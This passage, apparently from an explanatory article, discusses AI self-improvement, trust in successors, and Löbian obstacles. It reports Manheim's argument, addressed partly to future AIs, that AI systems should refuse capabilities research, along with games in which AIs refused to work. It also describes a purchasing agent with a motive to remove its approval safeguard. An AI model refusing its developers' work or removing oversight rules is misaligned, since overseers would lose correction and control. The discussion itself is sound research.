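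Salib's argument depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger in doing so, and aligning what it creates. An AI that learns to align its successors first never needs to pause. Neither does one that can first improve itself, then learns to align its successors, and only later recognizes the danger. An AI that recognizes the danger first will wait until it has both of the other abilities. In the last of the six possible orders, the AI improves itself for a while, recognizes the danger, and stops until it can align what it creates.

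Salib thinks an AI will most likely recognize the danger first, then learn how to improve itself, and only then learn how to align a successor. An AI needs some understanding of AI systems and their goals to improve itself, and that understanding is most of what it needs to see the danger. Aligning a successor also requires solving a problem that people have not solved. On this view, if the choice were up to AIs, progress would stall for a time at roughly human level.

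Critics found several ways round the danger. An AI might attach new tools to itself, much as a person could use a calculator. It might make temporary copies that do a task, make no copies of themselves, and are then gone, so their goals have little time to drift. It might have a very simple goal, which would make a successor's goals easier to check, so the danger would restrain an AI with complicated, humanlike values more than one whose only goal is to make paperclips. In reply to similar criticisms, Salib argued that safe improvements are probably also less transformative.

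An AI may also be in no position to refuse. Anthropic and other companies, not their models, decide what the next model is like. Manheim therefore argues that present models are "not actually self-improving" but creating their own replacements, which the company will train towards the company's goals. Manheim concludes that AI systems should refuse to do capabilities research, and addresses the essay partly to future systems that might read it, but concedes that a company can keep retraining a model that refuses until it gets one that doesn't.

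Competition makes refusal harder still. Suppose there are 100 AI systems able to build a successor, and each independently has a 99% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them refuse is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so somebody probably gets a willing one. Salib thinks AIs could overcome this because recent results in game theory suggest that programs can cooperate more easily than people. A commenter on Manheim's essay doubts it, since an AI may reason that another company's AI will go ahead anyway. Training would also favour AIs that believe what is convenient for their work, such as that their methods for aligning a successor are probably good enough. Another commenter answers that more capable AIs should be less uncertain about the danger than people are, and uncertainty is a large part of why people race.

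The evidence on either side is thin. One commenter describes a tabletop exercise in which misaligned AIs refused to improve themselves because they did not expect to control the result. In another game, an American AI would not work on capabilities until its company put people it trusted in charge. People play the AIs in these games, so the results mainly show what people expect AIs to do. Progress at the leading companies has sped up since Salib wrote, but that does not test the prediction, because the models do not decide whether development continues.

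### Which obstacles carry over

In all three cases, the trustor cannot foresee what a more capable trustee will do, whether the trustee is a later self, a new AI or an AI that people made.

Goodhart's law also applies widely, because it concerns selection by a proxy. An AI picking the best-scoring edit to its own code and a company picking the best-scoring model are open to the optimizer's curse in the same way. But an agent with an explicit goal can at least use it to judge what the proxy missed, which people often can't do.

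The difficulty of stating human values is an obstacle only when the trustor is a human or an AI acting for humans, a difference Demski and Garrabrant allowed for in 2018. Wentworth's examples suggest that even people would struggle to describe a stable version of their own values. Trained AIs may have a similar problem with their own learned goals, so the obstacle may not be purely human.

The Löbian obstacle hardly applies to people or language models, because neither acts only on proofs. People accept a colleague's conclusions without first proving that the colleague's logic is consistent, and Löb's theorem doesn't imply that they shouldn't.

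The procrastination paradox is a better guide to ordinary cases. People who always plan to start saving next year face the same problem without any formal logic. A company that leaves a safety problem for its next model to solve is also relying on a successor, and should be able to explain why that model will not leave the problem to the one after it.

### What one theory is good for

Under the 2025 definition, trusting an agent means not wanting to modify it. The best argument for studying the cases together is that this definition works in all of them. Without it, lasting safety properties, theories of rational choice, alignment and corrigibility would look like four unrelated subjects.

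Demski has also defended the work on more practical grounds. An AI that cannot justifiably trust itself may have a motive to change itself, and the change might remove a safeguard. Suppose a purchasing agent must ask a person before spending more than 1,000 dollars, and expects this rule to make its later self miss many bargains. It may follow the rule today and still see a reason to remove it for tomorrow. An argument that the agent is safe because it has the rule is therefore incomplete without a reason to expect the agent to keep it. This applies to any AI that can alter its own instructions, whether or not anyone calls the change self-improvement.

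The cases also occur together. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued that automating alignment research will be crucial to preventing ever-smarter AI systems from doing great harm. Under such a plan, even if people trusted the automated researchers, they would not necessarily trust the systems those researchers built. People might decline to modify the automated researchers because every available change would make them worse, while the researchers might be content with a successor that people would very much want to change. Somebody who studied only human oversight, or only AI self-trust, could easily miss this.

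### Whether ordinary reasoning is enough

Treating the cases as one also led researchers to spend years on self-reference, and critics doubted early on that real programs needed it. One critic, who had worked on program verification, pointed out that although no method can decide for every possible program whether it is safe, a self-modifying AI chooses its own changes and can keep to ones that are easy to verify, as engineers do. It could, for example, sort a program's possible states into a limited number of groups and check which groups can lead to which.

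Fallenstein replied that the difficulty has nothing to do with undecidable programs. The first AI in a line can examine the code of the second, but not that of the millionth, which a much more intelligent AI will design on principles the first does not know. So the first AI has to rely on a general argument, such as that every AI in the line approves only safe successors. If it makes that argument inside its own proof system, it runs into the Löbian obstacle.

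Another critic argued the opposite using the example of a kitchen robot. The robot works in a box with a red button that would kill a puppy if pressed. A thoroughly checked safety module vetoes any plan that might press it. The robot bakes badly, so its makers let it rewrite its own code, subject to the same veto. The module should easily approve a faster way to sort a list, and the critic asked whether it would really be unable to approve the changes needed for a much better robot.

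This is still a good question, and practice since then has mostly followed the critics. Amin's interpreter accepts a change only with a proof that existing results stay the same, and the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its successors. But the robot's rule is easy to specify because it concerns a button, and the interpreter's rule is just as definite. Neither example shows how to check that a redesigned planner still pursues the goals its makers intend.

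Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into Löb's theorem, but doubted that it could provide enough confidence. Suppose a computer emulation of a careful person makes a billion small edits to its own mind. For a 99% chance that no edit ruins the person's values, each edit may have at most about one chance in 100 billion of doing so:

$$10^{9} \times 10^{-11} = 0.01$$

Fallenstein expected the emulation either to lose its values or to give up long before the billionth edit, and knew of no way except formal proof to be confident enough in most of the edits. The figure depends on the assumption that one bad edit is fatal. If the emulation kept a copy of its earlier self to review the edits and reverse the bad ones, it could tolerate far more errors, as long as the gap in ability did not stop the copy from understanding the edits.

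### Leaving self-reference out

Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach and no longer thinks proof is the right starting point. Demski regards maximizing expected value as a better description of how agents behave, and would rather show that a system's safety properties persist under reasonable assumptions than have the system prove every action safe.

Wentworth questioned whether researchers should work on robust delegation early, calling it the hard mode of embedded agency. He would begin with a system that takes in information once, makes one decision and stops. People recognized that cats pursue goals long before anybody knew about evolution, and researchers might likewise understand what an agent is before they understand how agents develop or stay the same. Demski answered that a limited agent cannot expect to get any single decision right. At best it improves over time, so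 its relation to its later selves is already part of what makes it rational. Wentworth accepted that a full theory has to cover this, but still thought the simpler problem was the place to start.

Others would avoid self-modification by keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed. They would let the system inside it become very capable and look for arguments that it ends up with the desired properties. This would leave out the hardest part of the theory, in which an agent must approve changes to its own process for approving changes. If people need only limited help from AI, for instance to get through a dangerous period, they may never need a theory that covers arbitrarily capable successors.

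Demski objected that the fixed part might come to contain agents with their own views about self-improvement. If nobody knows what algorithm the network has learned, nobody can rule this out. Knowing what the learning process would eventually converge to doesn't help much, since interesting systems take too long to converge. The researcher who had suggested the approach replied that a good enough guarantee would also show that any such agents were too limited to improve themselves, but had no such guarantee to offer.

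A fixed top level matches how companies have built AI so far, with people choosing the training procedure and the network changing inside it. Keeping that level fixed becomes harder as AI systems take over the design of the procedure. Somebody then has to decide whether an AI may change the rules for training its successor, and the agent that most needs a reason to trust that decision may again be a human who did not write the rules and cannot fully check them.
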